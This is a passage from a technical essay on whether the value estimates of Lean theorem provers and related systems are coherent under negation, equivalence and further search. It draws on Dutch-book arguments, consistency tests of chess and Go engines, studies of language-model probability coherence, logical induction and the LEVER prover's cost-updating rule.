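Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, had experts reformulate 30 problems more thoroughly. For example, one problem changed from describing all weighted averages of three points to finding the smallest convex set that contains them. Of the 14 systems tested, 11 solved only the original more often than they solved only the reformulation, and the other three showed no difference. Goedel-Prover-V2 had the largest gap, with six problems solved only in the original form and none only in the reformulation. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the systems depend on how a problem is presented, but some reformulations may be harder to prove in Lean, for instance because they add a definition the prover has to unfold.

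### A Dutch book on a statement and its negation

Suppose a critic gives φ a value of 0.7 and its negation a value of 0.5, and the critic's developers read each value as the probability that the statement has a proof. Someone who bets at these prices would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if φ has a proof, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on the negation. A bookmaker sells this person both tickets for $1.20.

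| What turns out to be the case | Bookmaker receives | Bookmaker pays | Bookmaker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ has a proof | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| the negation has a proof | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| neither has a proof | $1.20 | nothing | $1.20 |

If the axioms are consistent, the bookmaker gains at least 20 cents without knowing anything about φ. Nobody has to settle whether a proof exists, because the bookmaker already has the money and will owe at most a dollar. The bookmaker loses only if the axioms are inconsistent, in which case both tickets pay and the loss is 80 cents.

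Suppose a statement gets a value of 0.3 and its negation gets 0.4. If these are credences in truth, the bookmaker can buy both tickets for 70 cents and collect a dollar, because one of the two statements is true. If they are estimates of provability, the bookmaker has no sure profit, because both tickets are worthless if neither statement is provable. A sum below 1 is therefore an error only for credences in truth.

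Inconsistent estimates can also make a prover lose computing time. Suppose it gives φ a 0.7 chance of being provable and ¬φ a 0.5 chance, and settling φ in either direction would save 10 minutes. If an attempt is worth its chance of success times its benefit, the prover should spend up to 7 minutes trying to prove φ and up to 5 trying to disprove it. If it commits to both searches in advance, it spends 12 minutes to save at most 10.

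### What training on disproofs can teach

Some provers also try to disprove statements, so their training data could contain information about negation. If a critic learns from success and failure, a statement and its negation can both be labeled 0 but never both 1. In a training set that contains every statement with its negation, the average label is therefore at most 0.5. If a network's outputs match the labels on average, its outputs for a statement and its negation will sum to at most 1 on average.

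Individual pairs can still violate the law. Suppose, for example, the prover proves 70% of algebraic identities and 50% of statements of the form "some number has this property". The negation of an identity has that second form, because it says that some number is a counterexample. If the network recognises only these two forms, it will rate the identity 0.7 and its negation 0.5. Each estimate is calibrated over its own group of statements, but together they allow the Dutch book above.

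Disproofs could correct this if the network learned to tell negated identities from other statements about the existence of a number. At most 30% of the negated identities have proofs, so their value would fall to 0.3 or lower. But squared error and cross-entropy score each output against its own label without comparing the two directly, so a network that misses the connection is penalized only for the resulting inaccuracy.

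A model cannot learn from disproofs the stricter law for truth, which requires credences in a statement and its negation to sum to 1. If a prover proves 30% of some group of statements, disproves 20% and leaves the rest unsettled, accurate estimates of its success average 0.3 for the statements and 0.2 for their negations. Credences in truth would have to divide the remaining 0.5 between the two, and the labels contain no information about how to divide it.

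AlphaProof's network learns even less about this from disproofs, because it is trained on the lengths of finished proofs. It could predict five remaining tactics for a statement and three for its negation, which the search formula would turn into scores of 0.96 and 0.98. Someone who treated these scores as probabilities of provability, and paid 96 and 98 cents for bets that each return a dollar if the proof exists, would lose at least 94 cents, since at most one bet could pay out. But each predicted length is conditional on a proof existing, and no training example penalises the network for predicting proof lengths for both a statement and its negation.

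A developer could instead penalise contradictions directly. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) tried this by training language models against a program that looks for profitable bets. The guaranteed profit from betting on statements and their negations fell by two orders of magnitude, but half the runs ended with uninformative probabilities. Adding a term that rewards calibration prevented this without reducing accuracy. A prover's critic would need a similar safeguard, since it could satisfy the law for provability by giving every statement a value of 0.

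### Chess engines

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a formal prover's value estimates are consistent under negation, implication or equivalence. The closest comparison is probably with game programs, some of which also combine a value network with tree search.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. They altered positions in ways that should leave the engine's evaluation the same, and measured how much it changed. Evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and in the main experiment the engine searched 400 positions for each one.

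| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluation moved by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| playing the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The rate for rotations and reflections is high partly because each result is the largest difference among several versions of a board, and partly because these boards were random arrangements rather than positions from real games.

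Large failures were rare but serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

Searching eight times as many positions reduced the engine's consistency failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Using 1,600 positions per search, Fluri and colleagues also compared random boards with boards that a genetic algorithm had optimised for inconsistency. Differences above 0.5 occurred on 0.05% of the random boards and on between 0.2% and 0.5% of the optimised ones, although differences above 0.05 were less common on the optimised boards. A low failure rate on ordinary inputs therefore doesn't rule out a much higher rate on inputs chosen to cause failures.

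The method carries over to provers more easily than the interpretation of its results. Leela is meant to estimate the result under best play, which is the same for a board and its reflection, so if the two evaluations differ, at least one is wrong. If a critic predicts one prover's success, its estimates for equivalent statements may correctly differ, as the results with rewritten problems show, but that difference would be an error if the critic were meant to estimate provability.

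Chess also has no counterpart to the law for negation, because White's gain is Black's loss and one number describes the position for both players. By contrast, proving a statement and disproving it are separate searches, and both can fail.

### Attacks on Go programs

A value network can also be badly wrong in a whole class of positions without anyone noticing. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes training an opponent to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

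The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the opponent plays poorly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and beat several programs without a computer's help.

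In the games KataGo lost, its value network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The network was much more accurate in self-play games, so good calibration on usual positions did not protect KataGo against an opponent who could choose unusual ones.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attack then stopped working, but after more training the opponent won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again and tried two others:

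| Defence | Result against newly trained opponents |
|---|---|
| more training from ring positions | lost 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move |
| nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | lost 81% at 512 positions per move, but only 4% to the same opponent at 4,096; another opponent won 42% at 65,536 |
| a different network architecture, the vision transformer | lost 78% at 65,536 |

The two defences that involved training on attacks worked well against those attacks. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring, which suggests that the networks learned to handle particular examples and not the general pattern.

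These attacks exploit inaccurate values rather than contradictory ones, since a network could rate every position consistently and still be wrong about rings. The attacks matter for provers mainly as a warning about testing, because a critic may look reliable on library theorems but give confident, wrong estimates for a kind of goal that is rare in the library.

The consequences would be different for a prover. Normally no opponent chooses its goals, although its own search favours states that the critic overrates. An overrated goal wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem, because Lean checks the proof. A service that accepted statements from strangers would be more vulnerable, because someone could use up its computing budget by submitting false statements that its critic rates highly.

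### Language models

Recent experiments are more directly relevant to critics that are prompted language models. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's contradictory answers count as inconsistent even if each comes from a separate conversation, because separate prompts are separate ways of estimating quantities in the same probability space. A bookmaker can bet against the model across several conversations just as well as in one.

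A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti lets researchers test many answers together. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that a finite set of probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if no Dutch book against it exists. Researchers can find the best Dutch book with linear programming, a standard optimisation method, without knowing how any of the events turned out.

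Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this to forecasts of stock returns. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 combinations of ranges in a separate session. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the two together 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833.

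Their measure of incoherence is the guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes. It equals the smallest amount such that moving each probability by no more than that amount can make the whole set coherent. For the stock example it is 0.011. For truth credences of 0.7 in a statement and 0.5 in its negation it is 0.10, since moving them to 0.6 and 0.4 makes them coherent.

Average incoherence across the 15 models ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of about 100. Their Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, so comparing the models on accuracy alone would have missed most of this difference. Incoherence was higher on questions that linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

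In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested consistency under negation by asking models 480 pairs of questions about whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. The two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1. The sums from Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what its variation between repeated calls could explain. Qwen3.8-27B's sums were off by 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities, and by 0.293 when Li and colleagues read them from its next-token probabilities for "yes" and "no". With the second method, it rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs.

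GPT-f's value estimate is also the probability of a single token, but GPT-f was trained to make that estimate, while Qwen had no training for the questions it answered. GPT-f could also reject both sides without contradiction, because it may prove neither.

Another test uses the law of total probability, under which the chance of an event is the average of its chances in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. In the example of two subgoals that need the same lemma, each subgoal's 0.7 chance follows from this law.

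Potash (2026) tested in *Latent Coherence* whether the probabilities given by seven recent models satisfy this law when the models have to infer the cases from evidence. In one type of problem, the model receives an inspection log for a faulty device and estimates, in separate calls, the probability of some event, of each of three possible faults, and of the event given each fault. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between the direct answer and the weighted average.

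Potash also reworded some questions to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26 on a log-odds scale (about 6 percentage points for probabilities near 50%). But GLM's gaps mostly averaged out over different wordings, whereas Gemini's mostly persisted. Averaging several answers would therefore make a critic like GLM more consistent, but it would help much less with one like Gemini.

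Claude Haiku 5.5, which served as critic in one of the two main runs of *VERITAS*, had the largest average gap, 0.37. Potash's problems do not involve proofs, so this figure is weak evidence of how large the gaps would be in *VERITAS*, but it makes that critic worth testing. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors against the known answers, so contradictions might also help identify unreliable estimates for unsolved theorems.

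### Betting against a frozen network

A trained critic is usually frozen while the prover runs, so a trader who finds one contradiction in its values can exploit it repeatedly. Suppose these values are credences in truth, and the critic offers every day to trade at 0.7 for φ and 0.5 for its negation. A trader who sells one share of each gains 20 cents a day without risk. The profit reaches $200 after 1,000 days and grows without limit. Such a market fails the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficient trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk.

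A logical inductor can also assign inconsistent prices, such as 0.7 and 0.5, on some days. It still satisfies the criterion because its prices adjust when a trader keeps betting on the same contradiction, until the contradiction disappears and the losses stop. A frozen network can't adjust its estimates in this way, so it has no way to stop its losses.

The comparison is less simple for provability estimates, because the Dutch book on provability relies on the axioms being consistent, and a theory such as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. An inductor that reasons from those axioms never gets a proof that the two tickets cannot both pay, so the criterion never counts the trader's profit as guaranteed. The inductor's prices for the two tickets can therefore add up to slightly more than 1, as a person's can if they allow for a small risk of inconsistency.

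Retraining produces a sequence of networks, which is closer to what the criterion describes than a single frozen network. The retrained Go networks then look like a market that corrects each known error and soon loses money because of a new one. An attacker who retrains after every correction is following a single strategy, and if that strategy kept winning forever with a reasonable amount of computation, it would count as exploitation. Nine rounds cannot establish this, because the criterion allows any finite number of losses. But the attackers often needed much less computing power than the defenders, under 5% in one case, and a logical inductor is supposed to withstand such weaker opponents.

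KataGo's developers could train it only against attacks that someone had already found. The logical induction algorithm instead uses the traders' strategies to set its prices before they trade, and it eventually accounts for every efficiently computable strategy.

### A test for an existing prover

The rewritten miniF2F problems make it fairly easy to test consistency directly in a Lean prover whose critic estimates success. A researcher would freeze the critic and record its value for each of the roughly 5,700 statements, without any search. They would also do this for the negation of each original problem and for some consequences, such as the same theorem with < weakened to ≤ in its conclusion.

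For negation, the researcher should report how much the critic's values for a statement and its negation exceed 1 when added together. Nearly all miniF2F problems are provable, so the test set should also include false statements and open problems, where a critic is more likely to give both sides a high value. A critic that never gives a value above 0.5 would always pass, so the researcher should also report calibration on the same statements.

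For equivalent statements, a difference in value means little until the researcher has also measured how often the prover succeeds on each version.

| Values for two equivalent statements | Success rates | What this suggests about the critic |
|---|---|---|
| differ | differ in the same way | it predicts this prover well, but its values are not provability estimates |
| differ | about the same | at least one value is wrong, whichever event it refers to |
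| about the same | differ | its values could be provability estimates, but they miss real differences in success |
| about the same | about the same | it is consistent under either reading |

With 64 attempts per statement, chance can produce a difference of up to about 17 percentage points between two success rates near 50%, so only larger differences would be informative. The researcher could run the search on 100 randomly chosen pairs to estimate how common contradictions are, and on the 100 pairs with the largest differences in value to find the worst contradictions. At 30 seconds per attempt, the 25,600 attempts on these 400 statements would take about nine days on one machine.

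A prompted critic's answers vary between calls, so testing it would require one more control. The researcher could ask each question several times and in several wordings, as Potash did, and count only the differences that remain.

For NanoProof, the test would have to compare predicted numbers of tactics, which equivalence also constrains. If one tactic turns φ into ψ and another turns ψ back into φ, their shortest proofs can differ in length by at most one tactic. Predictions of 4 and 12 tactics could not both be right about the shortest proofs, but they could both be right about the proofs NanoProof tends to find. Here too, the researcher would have to run the prover on both statements and compare the proof lengths with the predictions.

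## How estimates change with search and further training

A critic's estimates can agree with each other at one moment and still change badly over time. As a prover computes, its beliefs about unsettled facts should change, just as the probability that N is prime should rise when trial division rules out small factors. Three processes can change a prover's estimates:

| Process | What changes | Provers that do this |
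|---|---|---|
| search | the values of states in the current search, while the network stays fixed | HyperTree Proof Search, AlphaProof, LEVER |
| training on the results of many searches | the network, and with it the estimates for all goals | HyperTree Proof Search, AlphaProof |
| training during an attempt on one problem | both | AlphaProof and Aristotle, on hard problems |

### Search, retraining and training on one problem

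Suppose AlphaProof's network estimates that a goal needs seven more tactics, which it expresses as a value of −7. The search tries a tactic, and the network estimates that the resulting state needs three more. Counting the tactic just tried, that makes four, so the search moves the goal's value from −7 towards −4. The network has not changed and would still return −7 for the same goal. The revised value exists only in the search tree for this attempt.

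A model trained on the proofs that such searches find retains some of what the searches uncovered. Hubert and colleagues report that the final version of AlphaProof solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search, and that earlier versions solved fewer even with far more rounds.

An estimate of success can rise after retraining because the critic has become more accurate or because a better tactic model has made success more likely. For an estimate of provability, a rise the developers could have predicted would indicate an error in the estimates, since retraining does not affect whether a proof exists. AlphaProof trains its tactics and values together, so both effects can occur at once. A researcher could separate them by freezing the tactic model and retraining only the critic.

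AlphaProof discards failed attempts, so its network can't learn to lower an estimate from a failed search. Aristotle also trains its value function on unproven states, so training after a failed search can lower its estimates.

AlphaProof can combine search with further training while it attempts a hard problem. A language model generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. A copy of AlphaProof then practises on these and on the original problem, and trains on the proofs and disproofs it finds. Compared with a 12-hour search, this raised the share of past olympiad problems solved from 43.7% to 58.3%, and of Putnam problems from 39.4% to 56.1%. But it used 500 chip-days per problem, a thousand times as much computation as the search.

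Aristotle attempts the main problem and its lemmas, retrains on the search traces, and repeats. *Aristotle* reports that this process solved difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same search budget. It does not separately report how the value estimates changed, so better tactics could account for all of the improvement.

### Explicit updating in LEVER

LEVER, published in October 2026, estimates how much more money will be spent on language model calls. It is the clearest example of a prover that updates something like a belief, because it revises these estimates by an explicit formula.

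The search builds a graph of goals and decompositions. A decomposition is a Lean proof of a goal that relies on unproved subgoals, and its remaining work is the sum of theirs. A goal may have several decompositions, and its remaining work is that of the decomposition with the least. Each goal also has an estimate of the work a new decomposition would take. If that estimate is low enough compared with the best existing decomposition, LEVER prompts the language model for another one.

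This estimate starts as a prediction V₀ by a language model. After k attempts with costs v₁ to vₖ, it becomes

log(estimate) = (n log V₀ + log v₁ + … + log vₖ) / (n + k), where n = σ²/ρ².

Here σ is the spread in effort between attempts at the same goal, and ρ is the typical error of the predictions, both on a logarithmic scale. The prediction is given the same weight as n attempts. n is large when attempts vary a lot, because each one is then weak evidence, and small when the predictions are poor.

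Suppose the predicted cost is $0.064 and counts as two attempts, and two real attempts then cost $0.128 and $0.256, which are one and two doublings above the prediction. The average of 0, 0, 1 and 2 doublings is 0.75, so the new estimate is $0.064 × 2^0.75, or about $0.108. After the first attempt alone, the estimate would have been about $0.081. An ordinary average that also counts the prediction twice would give $0.128, because an expensive attempt has more influence without logarithms.

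Jain and colleagues tested the predictions on 64 goals held out of the prompt's examples. The model chose the correct cost range, out of seven, 34% of the time and was within one range 75% of the time. On average, its predictions were too low by a factor of 1.53.

These errors limit how much weight the predictions can have. Each of the middle ranges spans a factor of two, so a prediction that misses by two ranges is wrong by a factor of at least 2.8. A quarter of the predictions missed by at least two ranges, and these misses alone make ρ at least 0.52. Jain and colleagues had the model attempt each of 162 goals six times and measured σ as 0.615. The prediction therefore counts as at most 1.4 attempts, fewer than in the example. When LEVER predicts the length of a proof instead of its cost, n is 0.32, so the first attempt counts about three times as much as the prediction.

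The rule probably gives predictions slightly too little weight. In the formula's derivation, ρ is the distance between the prediction and the effort the goal typically takes. Jain and colleagues instead measured the distance between the prediction and the effort actual attempts took. That effort varies around the typical value, so their ρ includes some of that variation.

When an attempt ends without an acceptable Lean file, there is no cost to enter in the formula, so LEVER raises the estimate by one σ, which multiplies it by 1.85. In the example, a failure would raise the estimate from $0.108 to $0.20. The next conversation about that goal starts with a summary of the findings from earlier attempts, including any lemmas proved.

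The language model can also report that a subgoal is false and give an informal reason. LEVER then closes the subgoal and sets its cost to infinity, without a formal disproof. Jain and colleagues left out formal disproofs for simplicity, because searching for them can itself take a long effort.

An infinite cost has much the same effect as a probability of 0. LEVER's search never returns to a goal with infinite cost, so no later evidence can correct a mistake. In *VERITAS*, the prover proved one of the theorems that its critic had marked as false, so such mistakes do occur. Cromwell's rule, a principle from statistics, advises against probabilities of 0 or 1 for anything except logical truths and falsehoods. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a logical inductor can break this rule on a particular day but always recovers.

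LEVER solved 96.3% of 80 PutnamBench problems at an average cost of $0.95, with a budget of $3 per problem. The comparison system, an agent that works in one long conversation with the same language model, solved 80.0% at an average of $1.44. The averages include each unsolved problem at the full $3.

These results don't show how much the updating helped. Jain and colleagues attribute the savings mainly to LEVER's shorter conversations, in which it read 17.9 million tokens per problem, compared with the agent's 42.0 million. In rare cases, the estimates did change the search. On one problem predicted to cost $0.72, the first decomposition left three subgoals with predicted costs totalling $1.54, so LEVER rejected it before trying any of them. It then proved the theorem through a second decomposition predicted to cost $0.91.

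### The test for predictable drift

A reasoner who expects to raise an estimate later should do so immediately. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to estimates of mathematical quantities. One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the second is 4, which lowers it to 90 again. After all twenty digits have been calculated, the estimate is 78.

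The estimate fell by 12, and nobody could have predicted the drop. If the digits were random, their sum would have a standard deviation of about 13, so a change of 12 is unremarkable. A change is evidence of a mistake only if someone could have predicted its direction from information available earlier.

Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y after considering a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The requirement is

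G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The current estimate should equal the expected later estimate. Christiano and colleagues point out that an estimator could satisfy this trivially by giving its current estimate whenever it has to predict a later one. They therefore also consider requiring that its actual errors average zero over a known distribution of problems and be uncorrelated with chosen predictors. For one estimation problem, they prove that finding a linear estimator that meets this requirement is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems that probably have no efficient solution.

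For a prover, a researcher can compare recorded estimates directly. They would note the values of many states at one point in a search and again after a fixed amount of further work, without needing to know which goals are provable. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes such a test for language models, including models that debate a copy of themselves. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) runs it by fitting a line

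later estimate − earlier estimate = β₀ + β₁ × earlier estimate.

If the estimates have no predictable drift, both β₀ and β₁ are 0. Suppose states first rated 0.8 later average 0.7, and states first rated 0.2 later average 0.3. The slope β₁ is then −1/3, because the early estimates were too extreme. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, as if further work mostly reinforced the first estimate.

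Random variation alone can produce a negative slope. If a prompted critic happens to output 0.8 when it usually outputs 0.7, its next estimate will probably be lower even if nothing has changed. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* deals with this by predicting the current estimate from the previous one and using only the part of the current estimate that this prediction explains.

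The comparison must include goals that the prover has finished. Suppose a search has a 0.6 chance of finding a proof within its budget, and a 0.3 chance of finding it in the first half. If it reaches the halfway point without a proof, the chance should fall to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The average over all searches doesn't drift, because the successful ones now count as 1 and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.43 ≈ 0.6.

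A frozen critic that takes only the proof state as input gives that state the same score no matter how long the search has failed on it. In this example, the unfinished searches would stay at 0.6 and the average would rise to 0.72. This rise is predictable, so the scores cannot be correct estimates of success within the remaining budget. Selection causes downward drift, because a state that a search picks for its high score has often been overrated.

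LEVER's cost estimates should drift upwards for two reasons. First, the predictions start too low by a factor of 1.53. If a prediction counts as one attempt, the first completed attempt will raise the estimate by about 24% on average. Multiplying every prediction by 1.53 in advance would remove this bias. Second, a failure raises the estimate by 85%, but success alone does not lower it. If 20% of attempts fail, each completed attempt would have to lower the estimate by about 14% to balance the failures.

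Jain and colleagues deliberately introduced drift into their estimates of proof length by multiplying each prediction by 0.2, so that the search keeps looking for shorter proofs. Since the original predictions have no systematic bias, the first attempt should more than triple the estimate on average. The reduced number may guide the search well, but it is not an expected length.

Some training methods directly reduce drift. HyperTree Proof Search trains its critic on the search's revised values for open goals, and QEDCartographer trains its network on targets that use the network's own values after the next tactic. Both methods move an estimate towards a later one, but they can't correct an error that both estimates share. If a search multiplies the values of subgoals that always succeed together, the earlier and later values may agree and both be too low. A critic that always outputs 0.5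 also has no drift, at least until a search ends, so estimates have to be checked against outcomes as well as tested for drift.

### A value that rises until the first error

The idealised value in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* seems at first to fail the test, since it rises with every tactic that Lean accepts. Let V be the value before a tactic and q the chance that Lean accepts the tactic. If Lean accepts it, the value becomes V/q. If not, the value falls to 0 and stays there, because the model assumes that nothing can repair a proof after its first error. The expected value is

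q × (V/q) + (1 − q) × 0 = V,

so there is no predictable drift. For a proof with four tactics left, each with a 0.9 chance of being valid, V starts at 0.66 and rises through 0.73, 0.81 and 0.90 to 1. At every step, a 90% chance of a small rise balances a 10% chance of losing everything. Someone who examined only successful proofs would see a steady increase and might mistake it for drift.

But the balance holds only for an observer with no knowledge beyond what q reflects. Someone who recognised that `clear h₀` had made the goal false could predict that the value would later fall to 0.

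The paper describes a real attempt in which something similar happened. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find all functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The model substituted small numbers for a and b in nine ways, simplified the resulting equations and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. Lean accepted every step before `omega`, which failed because the goal involved an unknown function and statements about all integers. Under the idealised model, the value would have risen throughout the useless preparation. A critic that had learned what `omega` can do could have given a low value much earlier.

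The training method never calculates V. It gives every tactic in a successful proof a score of 1. In a failed proof, it gives tactics before the first error −0.05 and the rest −0.1. It sets these scores after Lean has checked the whole proof, so the test for drift does not apply to them.

### Does a new proof change the estimates for related goals?

In the earlier example of two subgoals, A and B, that need the same lemma, a proof of A should raise the chance of proving B from 0.7 to 0.875. Whether the prover's estimate for B changes before the next round of training depends on how the goals are connected:

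| Goal | Does its estimate change after a proof of A? |
|---|---|
| a goal above A in the search | yes, when the search passes A's new value upwards |
| another copy of A | yes, if the prover stores the copies as one goal |
| a goal whose input to the critic now includes the new result | possibly, if the critic rates it again |
| any other related goal, such as B | no |

Aristotle treats two states as the same if their goals, assumptions and variable names match, so one proof settles both. LEVER does the same for identical lemmas from different decompositions. Neither rule covers statements that are equivalent but not identical. A proof of n + k ≤ m + k would leave the value of k + n ≤ k + m unchanged, even though a single rewriting step turns one into the other.

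Aristotle can also place lemmas it has proved above the main theorem in the Lean file, where later proofs can use them. This may immediately raise the prover's chance of success. The value function uses nearly the same prompt as the tactic model, so its estimate can also rise, but only if the prompt includes the lemmas.

When LEVER records the cost of an attempt, it updates the estimates for the goals above that attempt, but not for a neighbouring goal like B. The language model predicts a goal's cost when the goal enters the graph, and the examples in its prompt all come from other problems. If the first five lemmas of a proof all cost twice as much as predicted, the prediction for the sixth will not reflect this. LEVER could add finished goals from the current search to the prompt and predict the costs of open goals again. This should be affordable, since predictions make up only 0.89%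 of its spending.

Training can spread a result more widely because all goals share one network. The report on Aristotle describes "cross-pollination between lemmas" from different proof sketches when the system retrains during an attempt. But the learning spreads to goals that the network represents similarly, which may not be the logically related ones. A proof of A could raise the estimate for a false goal that resembles it and leave the estimate for B unchanged.

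A logical inductor revises its probabilities for all sentences and gradually learns how the sentences are related. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of seven sentences of which exactly three are true, though it is hard to tell which. An inductor that has learned this pattern might give each sentence a probability of 3/7 (about 0.43). If it then finds that one is false, the probabilities of the other six must rise to an average of 0.5 to keep the total near 3. The inductor needs no retraining, because it already takes such relations into account when it sets probabilities. But this guarantee, like the others, puts no limit on how long the learning takes.

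Besides having no predictable drift in its probabilities, a logical inductor learns to trust its later beliefs. If it assumes that its later probability for a sentence will be above 0.8, it gives the sentence a current probability of at least roughly 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this when the assumption about the later probability allows a small margin of error.

None of the provers discussed here predicts its own later estimates in this way. Their developers decide when a search value should override the network's first score, and when a retrained network should replace the old one. Experiments could test whether the later estimates are accurate enough to justify these decisions. For instance, a researcher could record the critic's values for A, B and some unrelated goals, let the prover prove A, and record the values again before and after retraining. New searches from B would then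 show whether the critic's value for B had changed as much as the prover's chance of proving it.
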